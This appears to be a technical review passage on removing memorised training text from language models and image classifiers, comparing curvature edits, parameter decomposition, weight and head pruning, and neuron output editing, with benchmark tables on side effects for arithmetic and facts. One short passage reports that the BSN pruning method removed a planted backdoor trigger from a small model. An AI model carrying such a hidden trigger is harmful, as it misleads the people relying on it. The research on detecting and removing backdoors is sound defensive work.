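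The language test comes closer. It used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, so a model could not have learned the answers anywhere else. The experimenters fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the whole set and then tried to remove a tenth of it from the model. A second model, trained without that tenth, was the ideal result. They measured how many tokens of the answers they had tried to remove each edited model still got right, on a scale where the fine-tuned model scores 1 and the ideal model 0. The method scored 0.028 when the strength of the edit varied between layers, while the best compared method that retrains the model step by step scored 0.095.

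The closed-form method did worse on other measures. Tests for whether a text was in the training data detected the forgotten answers more easily than after the best retraining methods. Its privacy score was 0.645 out of 1, compared with 0.955 for a method called AltPO. AltPO also kept more of the model's general usefulness, scoring 0.986 compared with 0.926. However, the closed-form method was faster, taking about two minutes and a thirtieth of the computation.

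W⁺ may not be the place where the model stored the answers. Replacing W in the formula with the change that fine-tuning had made to W raised the score for remaining answers from 0.028 to 0.617. *AI Engram* attributes this to errors that build up from layer to layer, and acknowledges that the method identifies a part of the trained model that handles the target, not the change that originally stored it. The test also covers only text from fine-tuning. Passages that a model memorised during pretraining, among trillions of other tokens, could be harder to separate.

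### Learned parameter decomposition

SVD and the curvature basis both use perpendicular directions. Many researchers think that networks represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition). If so, perpendicular directions would have to mix several features. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of trained rank-one components plus a remainder Δ. The components don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

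A helper network reads the model's activations and gives every component a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 0 is a prediction that deleting the component at that token, fully or partly, will not change the model's output. To test these predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each component by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always stays in place, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training then minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

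1. the difference between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model when r is random,
2. the same difference when an optimiser chooses r to make it as large as possible,
3. the total causal importance, so that few components matter at any one token,
4. an extra penalty on components that matter at many tokens, which encourages a component with two unrelated jobs to split,
5. the size of Δ.

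The second term matters because two components can cancel each other out, so deleting only one would have an effect even if deleting both might not. An optimiser that searches for the worst combination will find such pairs.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available components ended up in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. Running the model with only the components whose importance exceeded 0.5 raised its loss from 2.71 to 3.02, a level it had first reached after 8% of its training. The importance values also fail under a strong attack. The worst choice of r found in 320 optimisation steps changed the predictions more than half as much as setting all the decomposed matrices to zero.

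People can describe the roles of many of the components. One in an attention layer responds to the word "it", another to "and", "or" and "but". Several in an MLP layer respond to the first character of an emoticon. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote the output direction of one of these by hand so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. They had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Still, the edit shows that people can use a component's description to predict what changing it will do.

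#### Is there a component for one memorised string?

The components in the case studies all respond to categories such as brackets, verbs or female names, and none is specific to a single memorised string. This does not show that the model has no components for single strings, because the method is poorly suited to finding them.

The objective rules out fake components for individual texts. Without random and adversarial masks, a decomposition could contain one component for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is switched off everywhere else. This would be a lookup table with no relation to the model's weights. The masks prevent this by switching on other texts' components at random, which would ruin the output. A component for a passage that the model really has memorised could pass the same test if it had no effect on other text, and the objective's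 fourth term would even favour it for being rare.

Such a component would be hard to find because it would rarely be active. Bushnaq and colleagues count a component as in use only if its average importance exceeds one in a million. A component that mattered only for a 48-token suffix would reach that level only if the passage appeared at least once every 48 million tokens. Training would also do little to separate the component from the remainder Δ, so some memorised text could be in Δ. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a chosen subset of text to save computation. Using known memorised passages as that subset would make them common enough to look for their components.

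Another of their experiments shows that a small set of weights that can reproduce a passage alone is not necessarily everything the model uses to recite it. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word after "The princess lost". Deleting all but six components raised this to 0.895. But when an optimiser chose how strongly to switch the other components back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that also guarded against such choices kept 150 components, and even those did not fully protect the prediction.

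### Grouping components by co-activation

Each learned component belongs to one weight matrix, so a mechanism that spans several matrices is split into several components. Regrouping them requires a measure of which components belong to the same mechanism. Two possible measures are Fisher similarity, which compares how components affect the model's output, and co-activation, which compares the tokens at which they matter.

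At Goodfire, Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, tested both on 20 small networks whose true mechanisms were known. He had predicted in advance that Fisher similarity would win. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one:

| Measure of similarity | Average score |
|---|---|
| Co-activation | 0.992 |
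| Full K-FAC | 0.248 |
| Random shuffling | −0.001 |
| Fisher similarity | −0.012 |

This is probably because unrelated mechanisms can have similar effects on the output. In an artificial test where components responded to independent inputs but pushed the output in the same direction, co-activation beat Fisher similarity by 0.484. The same problem could arise with two memorised passages that both make the model predict "the" at some point. Their components may score as similar on a measure based on outputs, even though the model never uses them together.

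Mayner then grouped the components of the 67-million-parameter language model into 1,024 clusters. Co-activation again did best at preserving the model's predictions with few clusters. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the clusters chosen by co-activation restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability of "her", while the K-FAC clusters restored 0.1%. However, the K-FAC clusters disturbed unrelated text less. Fisher similarity also scored best on a separate set of 27 artificial decompositions, at 0.36, but co-activation carried no useful signal there, so the result doesn't show that Fisher similarity is better when co-activation works.

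The curvature edit never groups components, so these results are not evidence against it. They matter more for collecting all the components, across several layers, that contribute to one memorised passage. Co-activation would be the better starting point for this, although Mayner did not test it on memorised text.

### Comparing the bases

| Basis | Data needed | Main cost | Order of the parts | Can a person read a part? |
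|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | None | One decomposition per matrix | By size | No guarantee |
| Curvature basis | General text | Forward and backward passes, about 20 million tokens for OLMo 2 | By curvature | No guarantee |
| Activation covariance | Target and reference examples | One forward pass over both sets | None, one part per target | The user chooses its meaning in advance |
| Learned decomposition | General text | Training the components and a helper network | None | Often |

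The learned decomposition needs more computing resources than the table suggests. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues give, the helper network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model they decomposed. OLMo 2 7B is about a hundred times larger than the decomposed model, and nobody knows yet whether the method will work at that size.

Ranking directions by curvature makes it possible to delete memorised content without knowing what it is, since one can remove the flattest directions first and stop when the model's performance starts to drop. Learned components have no such ranking, but a person can often inspect one before deleting it. One could test the two approaches against each other on a small model with known memorised passages. If flat directions hold those passages, the learned components that matter only for those passages should lie mostly in the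 part of the weights that the curvature edit removes.

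## Pruning weights picked out by known memorised examples

A memorised passage and a rarely needed rule can have the same average curvature, so curvature alone is not enough to tell them apart. Someone with a list of memorised examples can instead look for the parts of a network that matter for those examples and for little else. Methods that do this differ in what they delete, which ranges from single weights to whole attention heads, and in whether they also suppress memorised content that was not on the list.

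### Layers, neurons and dropout in image classifiers

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) found evidence against the earlier view that networks memorise mainly in their last few layers. The researchers trained image classifiers for 50 epochs with 10% label noise, then reset one layer's weights to their values from earlier in training. Before epoch 30, the networks had fitted fewer than 20% of the wrong labels, so rewinding a layer to that point should have erased any labels stored there. Rewinding the final layers had little effect. The layers where rewinding did have an effect varied between architectures, and rewinding them affected correctly labelled images too.

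In a stricter test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting values, froze the others, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retraining had excluded those images. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels. A failure to reproduce them would be harder to interpret, because the reset layer might have stored the labels or the retraining might have found a different solution. When one layer was retrained on handwritten digits, the network gave more than 70% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels partway through retraining but fewer than 10% by the end.

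Maini and colleagues then searched for smaller units, mostly channels. To find the ones that matter for a given image, they used the gradient of

(loss on this image) − (average loss on a random batch).

The method sets the unit with the highest score to zero, recomputes the scores, and repeats this until the network's prediction changes. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, this meant zeroing an average of 5.1 units for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing the units for a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy on the rest of the training set by less. The units were scattered across similar layers for both kinds of image.

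The low count shows that memorised labels are easy to disrupt, but the five units may not contain the whole memory. Most of what the network has learned about dogs counts against the label "teapot", so a small disturbance may be enough to change its answer.

*Example-tied dropout* reserves channels for memorisation in advance. A fixed fraction of each layer's channels is always active during training. Each training image also gets a small set of the remaining channels, which are active only when that image is in the batch. Features that help with many images can develop in the permanent channels, while an arbitrary label is easiest to fit using the channels assigned to its image. After training, the method switches off all the image-specific channels.

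| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, before and after | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

Most of the correctly labelled images that the network lost were ambiguous or unusual, or had wrong labels in the original dataset. This fits Feldman's argument that a learner cannot tell useful rare examples from errors. Test accuracy still rose on CIFAR-10, presumably because losing the wrong labels helped more than losing the rare images hurt.

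Ordinary dropout does not have this effect. A classifier trained with it still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels when a comparable share of the network was active. The main limitation of example-tied dropout is that it must be used during training, so it cannot help with a model that is already trained.

### BalancedSubnet

Example-tied dropout also failed on text when Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025) tried it on small language models in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. It prevented memorisation, but the models did not learn ordinary text, and their perplexity on test text stayed above 500 throughout training.

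Their own method, BSN, edits a finished model. It learns a mask, which is a choice of K weights to delete:

1. Give every weight a random score.
2. Temporarily set the K weights with the largest scores, ignoring sign, to zero.
3. Run a mixed batch of memorised passages and ordinary text, and compute J = w × (loss on ordinary text) − (1 − w) × (loss on memorised passages).
4. Adjust the scores to lower J, leaving the weights themselves unchanged.
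5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 20 passes through the data, then delete the K weights with the largest scores for good.

Sakarvadia and colleagues tried values of w from 0.5 to 0.9, and values of K from 0.001% to 30% of the weights. Each weight is either deleted or kept, so a tiny change to its score usually makes no difference. Step 4 therefore treats this yes-or-no choice as a smooth function when it computes gradients (a straight-through estimator).

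Subnet is the same method without the term for ordinary text, so comparing the two shows how much that term contributes. The table gives results for two Pythia models, including the share of the memorised passages that each model still reproduces. "Greedy" is a version of Maini and colleagues' search that deletes one weight at a time.

| Method | Recited, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Recited, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B |
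|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 21.98 | 89.3% | 19.46 |
| Greedy | 4.4% | 32.35 | 1.4% | 34.57 |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.08 | 3.2% | 29.41 |
| BSN | 9.1% | 23.02 | 6.5% | 22.73 |

BSN leaves slightly more recitation than Greedy but damages the model far less. It also took only about four minutes on the larger model, compared with ten hours for Greedy.

Sakarvadia and colleagues also adapted Optimal Brain Surgeon, which normally deletes the weights with the lowest saliency. They computed saliency on memorised passages and deleted the weights with the highest values. On a small language model, this cut recitation of noisy sequences from 13.1% to 1.3% but left intact a planted backdoor, a trigger that always produces the same output. BSN removed both the recitation and the backdoor, although removing the backdoor raised perplexity from 63 to 72. The saliency method needed too much memory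 to run on the Pythia models.

One weakness of BSN is that J has no lower limit, because the loss on a memorised passage can grow indefinitely. The search can therefore keep lowering J by making the passage less probable, even though a model that had never seen the passage would assign many of its words a fairly high probability. This may be why the BSN-edited OLMo 2 model repeats "measure" when given the opening of a memorised passage.

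The original experiments include one test on unseen sequences. In this test, which used small models trained on number sequences, BSN cut the response to a planted trigger from 99.5% to 0% with almost no loss of accuracy. But all the sequences shared the same trigger and the same kind of continuation, so they amount to a single memory. The quotes Merullo and colleagues used were a harder test because they did not resemble BSN's forget set.

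### Comparing Fisher information

Selective synaptic dampening takes a more direct route, comparing how much each weight matters for the forget set with how much it matters for the training data as a whole. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measure importance by the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which gives the curvature along each individual weight. Let Fᵢ(forget) and Fᵢ(all) be the values for weight i on the two datasets. If

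Fᵢ(forget) > α Fᵢ(all),

the method multiplies the weight by λFᵢ(all)/Fᵢ(forget), or by 1 if that is smaller. Weights below the threshold stay as they are.

In most of their ResNet experiments, α = 10 and λ = 1. A weight 20 times as important for the forget set as for the training data then shrinks to 5% of its size. Every weight that passes the threshold shrinks by at least 90%, so the method is close to pruning.

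This comparison can distinguish cases that have the same average curvature. In the earlier dataset of 10,000 examples, one direction stored a memorised example and another applied a rule needed for 50 examples, and both had an average curvature of 0.05. Suppose each direction were a single weight and the forget set contained only the memorised example. The ratio would be 500/0.05 = 10,000 for the weight that stores the example and 0 for the weight that applies the rule, so the method would remove almost all of the first weight and leave the second unchanged.

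In a real network, a memorised example may depend on a combined change to many weights, none of which stands out individually. The method can also fail when the forget set is too large. If the forget set makes up a share s of the training data, the ratio cannot exceed 1/s, because the forget set also contributes to Fᵢ(all). With α = 10, the method cannot change any weight if the forget set is a tenth of the data or more.

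Foster and colleagues tested the method mainly by removing whole classes. When they removed the "rocket" class of CIFAR-100, accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 76.3% to 74.5%. The edit changed 1.7% of the weights. They also ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's output whether an image was in its training data. The attack classified 93.4% of the rockets as training data before the edit and 2.2% afterwards, compared with 1.0% for a model retrained without rockets.

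Forgetting 100 random CIFAR-10 images is a better test of memorisation, because the rest of each class remains. A ResNet retrained without them still classified 94.1% of these images correctly, so there is little for any method to remove. The attack flagged 74.2% of them in the retrained network, 75.8% in the unedited one and 72.7% in the edited one, so by this measure the edit brought the network hardly any closer to retraining.

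Foster and colleagues use the retrained model as their standard because forgetting too much can reveal what someone deleted. If a model classifies every aircraft correctly except one Boeing, which it labels a mushroom, an attacker can guess that the Boeing was deleted. BSN's objective doesn't compare the pruned model with a retrained one.

As with K-FAC, computing the Fisher values with real labels could hide the weights that matter for memorised examples. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) replaces the Fisher diagonal with a measure of how sensitive the size of the model's output is to each weight. This measure needs no labels, and the paper reports results competitive with existing methods.

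### Tracing memorisation through training

The methods so far either examine only the finished model or impose a structure on the model beforehand. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, look for the weights whose changes during training led the model to memorise a passage. They studied Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training.

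Suppose one training step subtracts u from the weights. The loss on a sequence x then changes by exactly

−Φ · u,

where Φ is the gradient of that loss, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The update u is a sum of parts: one for each training sequence in the batch, one for momentum carried over from earlier steps, and one for weight decay. The dot product is also a sum, with one term for each weight. Each change in the loss therefore splits into contributions from particular training sequences through particular weights.

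For example, a model might have two weights, with Φ = (2, −1), and a copy of x in the batch might contribute u = (0.3, 0.1). The copy then changes the loss by −0.6 through the first weight and by +0.1 through the second, or −0.5 in total. Only the first weight helps to memorise x.

The split is exact for a real training step, but Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the steps. The Pythia release does not include the optimiser's internal state, so they left out momentum and estimated the rest of the state from 256 other sequences. At each of 33 checkpoints, they added their chosen sequences to a batch of training text and computed the update that would have followed.

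Eichin and colleagues studied 32 "recited" sequences, which occur more than five times in the training data, and 32 "recollected" ones, which occur at most five times. They measured how closely the update from a sequence's own copy aligned with the direction that lowers the loss on that sequence. The cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones, and about 0.18 for sequences the model had not memorised.

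Updates from other training text tended to raise the loss on recited sequences but had almost no average effect on recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited sequences need many copies because the rest of training keeps overwriting them, while recollected sequences occupy directions that other text does not affect. This comparison has a selection effect, since a rare sequence that other text did overwrite would not have been memorised by the end of training, but the result still fits the dilution argument.

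#### Deleting the weights

Eichin and colleagues chose which weights to delete by adding up each weight's contribution to memorising the 64 sequences, over all checkpoints up to a given step. They set the weights with the largest contributions to zero and checked whether Pythia-1B could still continue a 32-token prefix with the correct 32 tokens.

When the weights were picked using contributions up to step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, deleting 0.02% of the eligible weights stopped nearly all recitation. When contributions from later in training were included, deleting 0.002% was enough. Pythia-1B has about 800 million weights outside its embeddings, so these percentages amount to roughly 160,000 and 16,000 weights. The smaller deletions raised the loss on sequences the model had not memorised by less than 0.1, which means perplexity rose by at most about 11%.

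Eichin and colleagues excluded the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. Embedding weights had some of the largest contributions during training, but deleting them damaged ordinary predictions as quickly as it reduced recitation. A weight with a large contribution is therefore not necessarily a good one to delete.

The main weakness is that the same 64 sequences were used both to choose the weights and to test the result. The experiment shows that pruning a tiny set of weights is enough to stop the model from reproducing these sequences, but not whether the same weights matter for other memorised text. Choosing the weights with half of the sequences and testing on the other half would help answer this.

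#### Why one attention head can be enough

Pruning weights picked out by some memorised sequences may also affect others. An update from one recited sequence tended to lower the loss on the other recited sequences too, and until about step 20,000 this overlap came largely from attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, in the lower layers. Eichin and colleagues deleted heads one at a time in the three attention layers with the most overlap. Most deletions had little effect, but without head 0 of the first layer, Pythia-1B could reproduce only five of the recited sequences and one of the recollected ones.

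A single head in the first layer is unlikely to store 64 passages. More plausibly, it helps process the prefix into a form that later layers need to continue it, so deleting the head disrupts the recall of many passages. Eichin and colleagues similarly describe the head as part of a shared mechanism that forms early in training.

Deleting the head also raised the loss on sequences that the model had not memorised by about 0.25, a 28% rise in perplexity. Some recitation may therefore have failed because of general damage to the model, although most of the other heads tested had no comparable effect on recitation.

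Eichin and colleagues found that deleting a single head was enough in the models they tested with up to 1 billion parameters, but not in those with 1.4 billion or more. In the larger models, the overlap between memorised sequences moved to higher layers. They suggest that the mechanism there is more refined and exists in several copies, so if one head were deleted, others would still perform the same function. Their search covered only a few layers, so it could also have missed an important head.

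### Choosing heads without memorised examples

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* removes many heads and uses no memorised examples to choose them. It gives each head a gate that is either open or closed, and learns the gates by minimising

max(0, loss with gates − original loss) + λ × (sum of the gate values).

The first term penalises any increase in loss on ordinary text, and the second penalises every gate that stays open. The method then deletes the heads whose gates are closed. In the main experiments, the ordinary text came from Wikipedia.

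The control removed the same number of heads at random, averaged over five runs. These are the results for 20,000 sequences that each Pythia model could originally recite from a 32-token prefix:

| Model | Heads removed | Recited after chosen pruning | Recited after random pruning | Perplexity: original, chosen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 2,875 | 4,326 | 7.56, 7.32, 18.30 |
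| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 3,500 | 4,751 | 6.90, 6.73, 17.20 |

Random pruning also removed most of the recitation, and with 50-token prefixes the two kinds of pruning had almost the same effect. The results are therefore not evidence that the redundant heads specialise in memorisation.

Perplexity may also understate the damage here, because the gates were trained on Wikipedia text and perplexity was measured on other text from the same collection. A model that loses more than a third of its heads and improves on Wikipedia may still have become worse at code or dialogue. Choosing heads with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removed fewer heads and suppressed less recitation. Neither pruned model was tested on the benchmark used to choose heads for the other.

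The study also suggests that recitation may be so fragile because many heads add to the model's confidence when it recites, so removing a large share of them lowers that confidence. On memorised text, pruning cut the gap between Pythia-2.8B's scores for its top token and the runner-up from 8.79 points to 3.60. On other text, the gap fell only from 2.01 to 1.86.

Pruning can reduce or increase recitation, depending on which weights are removed. *Pruning as a Defense* (Gupta, Waghela and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple pruning techniques reduce it. *Controllable Memorization in LLMs via Weight Pruning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to choose weights whose removal either suppresses or amplifies memorisation. It reports up to 89.3% suppression on a partial-match measure and up to 40.9% amplification of exact recitation, both relative to the original models.

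### Editing what a neuron writes

A neuron in an MLP layer can contribute to several unrelated features, and setting it to zero removes all of them. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, change what the neuron contributes instead. An MLP layer's output is a sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its output vector, a column of the down projection. The method leaves the activation alone and edits vᵢ.

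Each edit starts from one prefix and the continuation that the model recites after it. The method picks a token in the continuation and finds up to five MLP layers whose output favours that token. In each layer, it selects up to five neurons whose contributions are closest to the model's running total of activations. It then changes these neurons' output vectors to lower the token's score while disturbing other tokens' scores as little as possible.

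A model has far more tokens than an output vector has entries, so the edit usually achieves only a fraction c of the requested change. With the settings that Hakimi and colleagues use, a neuron's support for the token is multiplied by

1 − 21c.

If c = 0.1, the multiplier is −1.1, and the neuron now suppresses the token. If c = 0.01, the multiplier is 0.79, and most of the neuron's support for the token remains. In a version that edits only one position, all 28 continuations with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those with a typical c of at least 0.2. The main version therefore edits the positions with the largest expected suppression relative to the size of the edit.

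The main test used 634 continuations of 20 tokens from OLMo-7B, which predates OLMo 2. Hakimi and colleagues restored the original weights after each edit. They counted a continuation as recoverable if any of 21 outputs, produced with several decoding methods, came close to the original. The comparison method, REVS, also edits output vectors.

| Method | Average updates per continuation | Still recoverable | Damage to other uses of the same tokens |
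|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector editing, up to 5 updates | 5 | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Output vector editing, up to 20 updates | 19 | 2.1% | 53.3% |
| REVS | 376 | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The last column covers other contexts in which the unedited model correctly predicted one of the edited tokens. Editing does large damage to these predictions, although single edits with five updates barely changed perplexity on Wikipedia text or accuracy on standard tasks. Deleting a name from one passage can therefore make the model worse at producing that name in other contexts. The advantage over REVS depends on the model, because REVS left fewer continuations recoverable on all three of the other models tested.

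Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use known training sequences to learn which activations indicate memorisation, then correct those activations as the model generates text, leaving the weights unchanged. The correction applies only at positions where those activations appear, but anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

### Reach beyond the list

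| Method | What the user supplies | What it removes | Effect on other memorised examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy neuron removal | One image | Channels | Not measured separately |
| Example-tied dropout | No list, but control of training | Channels reserved for each image | Nearly all wrong labels disappear |
| BSN | Memorised passages and ordinary text | Single weights | 60% of new quotes survive in OLMo 2 7B |
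| Selective synaptic dampening | A forget set and the training data | Most of the value of single weights | Not measured |
| Eichin and colleagues' method | 64 memorised sequences | Single weights or one head | Not measured |
| Head pruning | Ordinary text | Hundreds of heads | 82–86% of recitation disappears in Pythia |
| Output vector editing | One prefix and its continuation | Part of a neuron's output | Not measured |

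Example-tied dropout and head pruning clearly affect the largest number of memorised examples, and they are the only two methods that do not need a list of them. Example-tied dropout covers every training example by design, and head pruning weakens attention for all text.

Narrow edits can also do more damage as they accumulate. Hakimi and colleagues applied 100 edits to OLMo-7B without restoring the weights between edits, using up to five updates for each. After 50 edits, perplexity had risen by an average of 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. After 100, the average increase was 53, ranging from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits.

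## What the curvature edit does to facts, arithmetic and reasoning

Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so a model can lose a skill that such text seldom needs and still score almost as well as before. Merullo and colleagues therefore ran OLMo 2 7B through a range of benchmarks before and after the curvature edit. They give the results as shares of the unedited model's score:

| Kind of task | Share of the unedited score |
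|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy tasks | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

They interpret this as a spectrum from recitation to reasoning, but the individual scores fit it less neatly. The edited model keeps only 40% of its score on multistep arithmetic and 63% on object counting, both below the published range for arithmetic. The next table gives some of these scores, along with those for BSN.

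| Task | Unedited | Curvature edit | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| TriviaQA, source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| PopQA, from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

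TriviaQA is the most useful comparison for facts because the models are tested on it both with and without the source text. The unedited model scores no better with the text than without it. The edited model scores 7 points better with the text, so it can still find an answer in a passage, but it has lost some of its ability to produce the answer from its weights.

The share of its original score that a model keeps after the edit can mislead on multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone earns points. On puzzles about tracking three shuffled objects, the unedited model scored 34.8% and the edited one 37.2%, but with only three options, neither did much better than chance. Allowing for guessing makes the contrast between logic and arithmetic larger. On Winogrande, a two-option test of what a sentence refers to, the score fell from 77.2% to 75.5%, so the model kept 94% of its lead over guessing.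 On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten options, the score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, and the model kept only about 44% of its lead.

It is doubtful that the edit improves reasoning. On Boolean expressions, the edited model gets 12 more questions right out of 250. On logical deduction puzzles, the score rose with three objects, stayed the same with five and fell with seven, which looks like noise. Merullo and colleagues give an example of a Boolean problem that only the edited model gets right: "False or not (True) and False". Both models wrongly conclude that "False or not (True)" is true. The original then joins this to the final "False" with "or" and answers "True". The edited model joins them with "and", which gives "False" whatever comes first, so it gets the right answer without reasoning any better.

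### Where the sums go wrong

On one problem from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the edited model plans the solution correctly but gets the final addition wrong. In the problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and edited models write out the same solution, correctly find 80 and 160, and set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answers 260, while the edited one answers 220.

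This is a single example, and Merullo and colleagues note that not all of the edited model's solutions follow the original so closely. But the benchmark scores show the same pattern. Of the 27 difficult tasks in BigBench-Hard, the edited model lost most on object counting, multistep arithmetic and following walking directions, which requires counting steps. On MMLU-Pro, the model's mathematics score fell by about a third, while its computer science score barely changed, from 26.1% before the edit to 26.3% after.

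Errors compound over the steps of a long solution, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy on GSM8K. If a problem needs four calculations and the edit lowers the chance of getting each one right by 10%, the model solves 66% as many problems as before (0.9⁴), which is almost exactly the share of its GSM8K accuracy that it kept. Compounding cannot explain the whole effect on arithmetic, because accuracy also fell sharply on SimpleMath, which consists of single additions and subtractions of two-digit numbers.

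General damage alone, at least as measured by perplexity, doesn't explain the drop in maths performance either. BSN left the model with a slightly higher perplexity than the curvature edit did, but the model still solved 61.0% of the GSM8K problems. BSN did more harm on other tasks. It lowered the score for judging whether sentences about sport are plausible from 84.0% to 66.4%, and the score for choosing the natural order of adjectives from 77.2% to 58.8%. The curvature edit barely affected the first score and lowered the second by 4.4 points.

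### Rare facts lose more

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on a dataset of 26 factual relations, such as the capital of a country. As the dilution argument predicts, accuracy changed by only a few points on the most frequent relations, including a country's largest city and a band's lead singer, but fell steeply on the least frequent. For the chief executives of companies, it fell by 78% relative to the unedited model.

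However, the researchers used a proxy for frequency instead of counting how often each fact occurs in OLMo 2's training data. They ordered the relations by how readily a model comes to represent them linearly, meaning roughly that one fixed linear map leads from the subject to the answer. This tends to correlate with frequency, but not perfectly. The ordering also came from the first OLMo model, which had different training data.

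Relations differ in other ways too. There are about 200 countries and vastly more companies, and companies change their chief executives. If the model had only weak confidence in facts about chief executives before the edit, any disturbance might make it lose most of them. OLMo 2's training data is public, so a cleaner test could count how often each company appears with its chief executive, then compare common and rare facts within that relation.

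### Does arithmetic work like recitation?

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on specialised, narrowly used directions, whether or not the model has memorised the individual sums. This is a more cautious reading of the results than saying that the model stores sums and facts much as it stores memorised passages. As evidence, they compare how strongly different inputs activate the sharp and flat directions in the three layers they edited. Memorised passages activated the flat directions about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA, a test on which the edited model did well. Two-digit sums also tended to activate the flat directions more strongly than ordinary text did.

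The ratios match the losses, but they have the same weakness as the earlier comparison of memorised and ordinary passages. A prompt full of short sums is unusual text, which alone could explain why the model uses the flat directions more when processing it.

#### A general mechanism that few inputs use

A general circuit for addition could still look flat if few tokens use it. Suppose one token in 1,000 uses it, through input and output directions that no other token uses. Averaging over all tokens then lowers its curvature by a factor of 1,000, and K-FAC lowers the estimate by a factor of a million because it averages the input and output sides separately. The curvature edit would therefore delete the circuit early.

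Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found something close to this in Llama-3-8B. They gave the model the same calculations as bare sums, word problems and Python code, and ranked the MLP neurons in its later layers by how much each affected the answer. A core of neurons ranked highly in all three formats. For addition and subtraction, the model kept nearly all of its performance when they preserved between 100 and 500 shared neurons per layer and set the others in those layers to their average activations. Removing the shared neurons destroyed the model's performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

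A further test used calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the wrong additions and subtractions, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. This would be surprising if the model reproduced sums from memorised text, because a word problem and a line of code have little text in common.

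Each neuron responds to a pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and many neurons together produce the answer, without the column addition that children learn at school. For example, one neuron might boost results between 95 and 105 and another might boost multiples of ten, which together pick out 100. This method is more general than a table of memorised sums but more piecemeal than a single algorithm. If the edit weakened some of these neurons, the model would probably give wrong answers that have some of the right properties. The answer of 220 in the sheep problem fits this, since its first and last digits are right, but a single example is weak evidence.

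#### The choice of layers and text

The study of Llama-3-8B also raises the possibility that the harm to arithmetic depends more on which layers are edited than on the curvature of the components removed. Naganna and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the answer from the model's activations. In all three formats, the classifiers' accuracy first exceeded 50% at layer 19 and peaked at layer 29. OLMo 2 7B has 32 layers, like Llama-3-8B, and the curvature edit changes layers 23 to 25. If the two models do arithmetic at similar depths, Merullo and colleagues edited layers that OLMo 2 7B uses to compute its answers. Deleting other components from those layers might have done similar harm.

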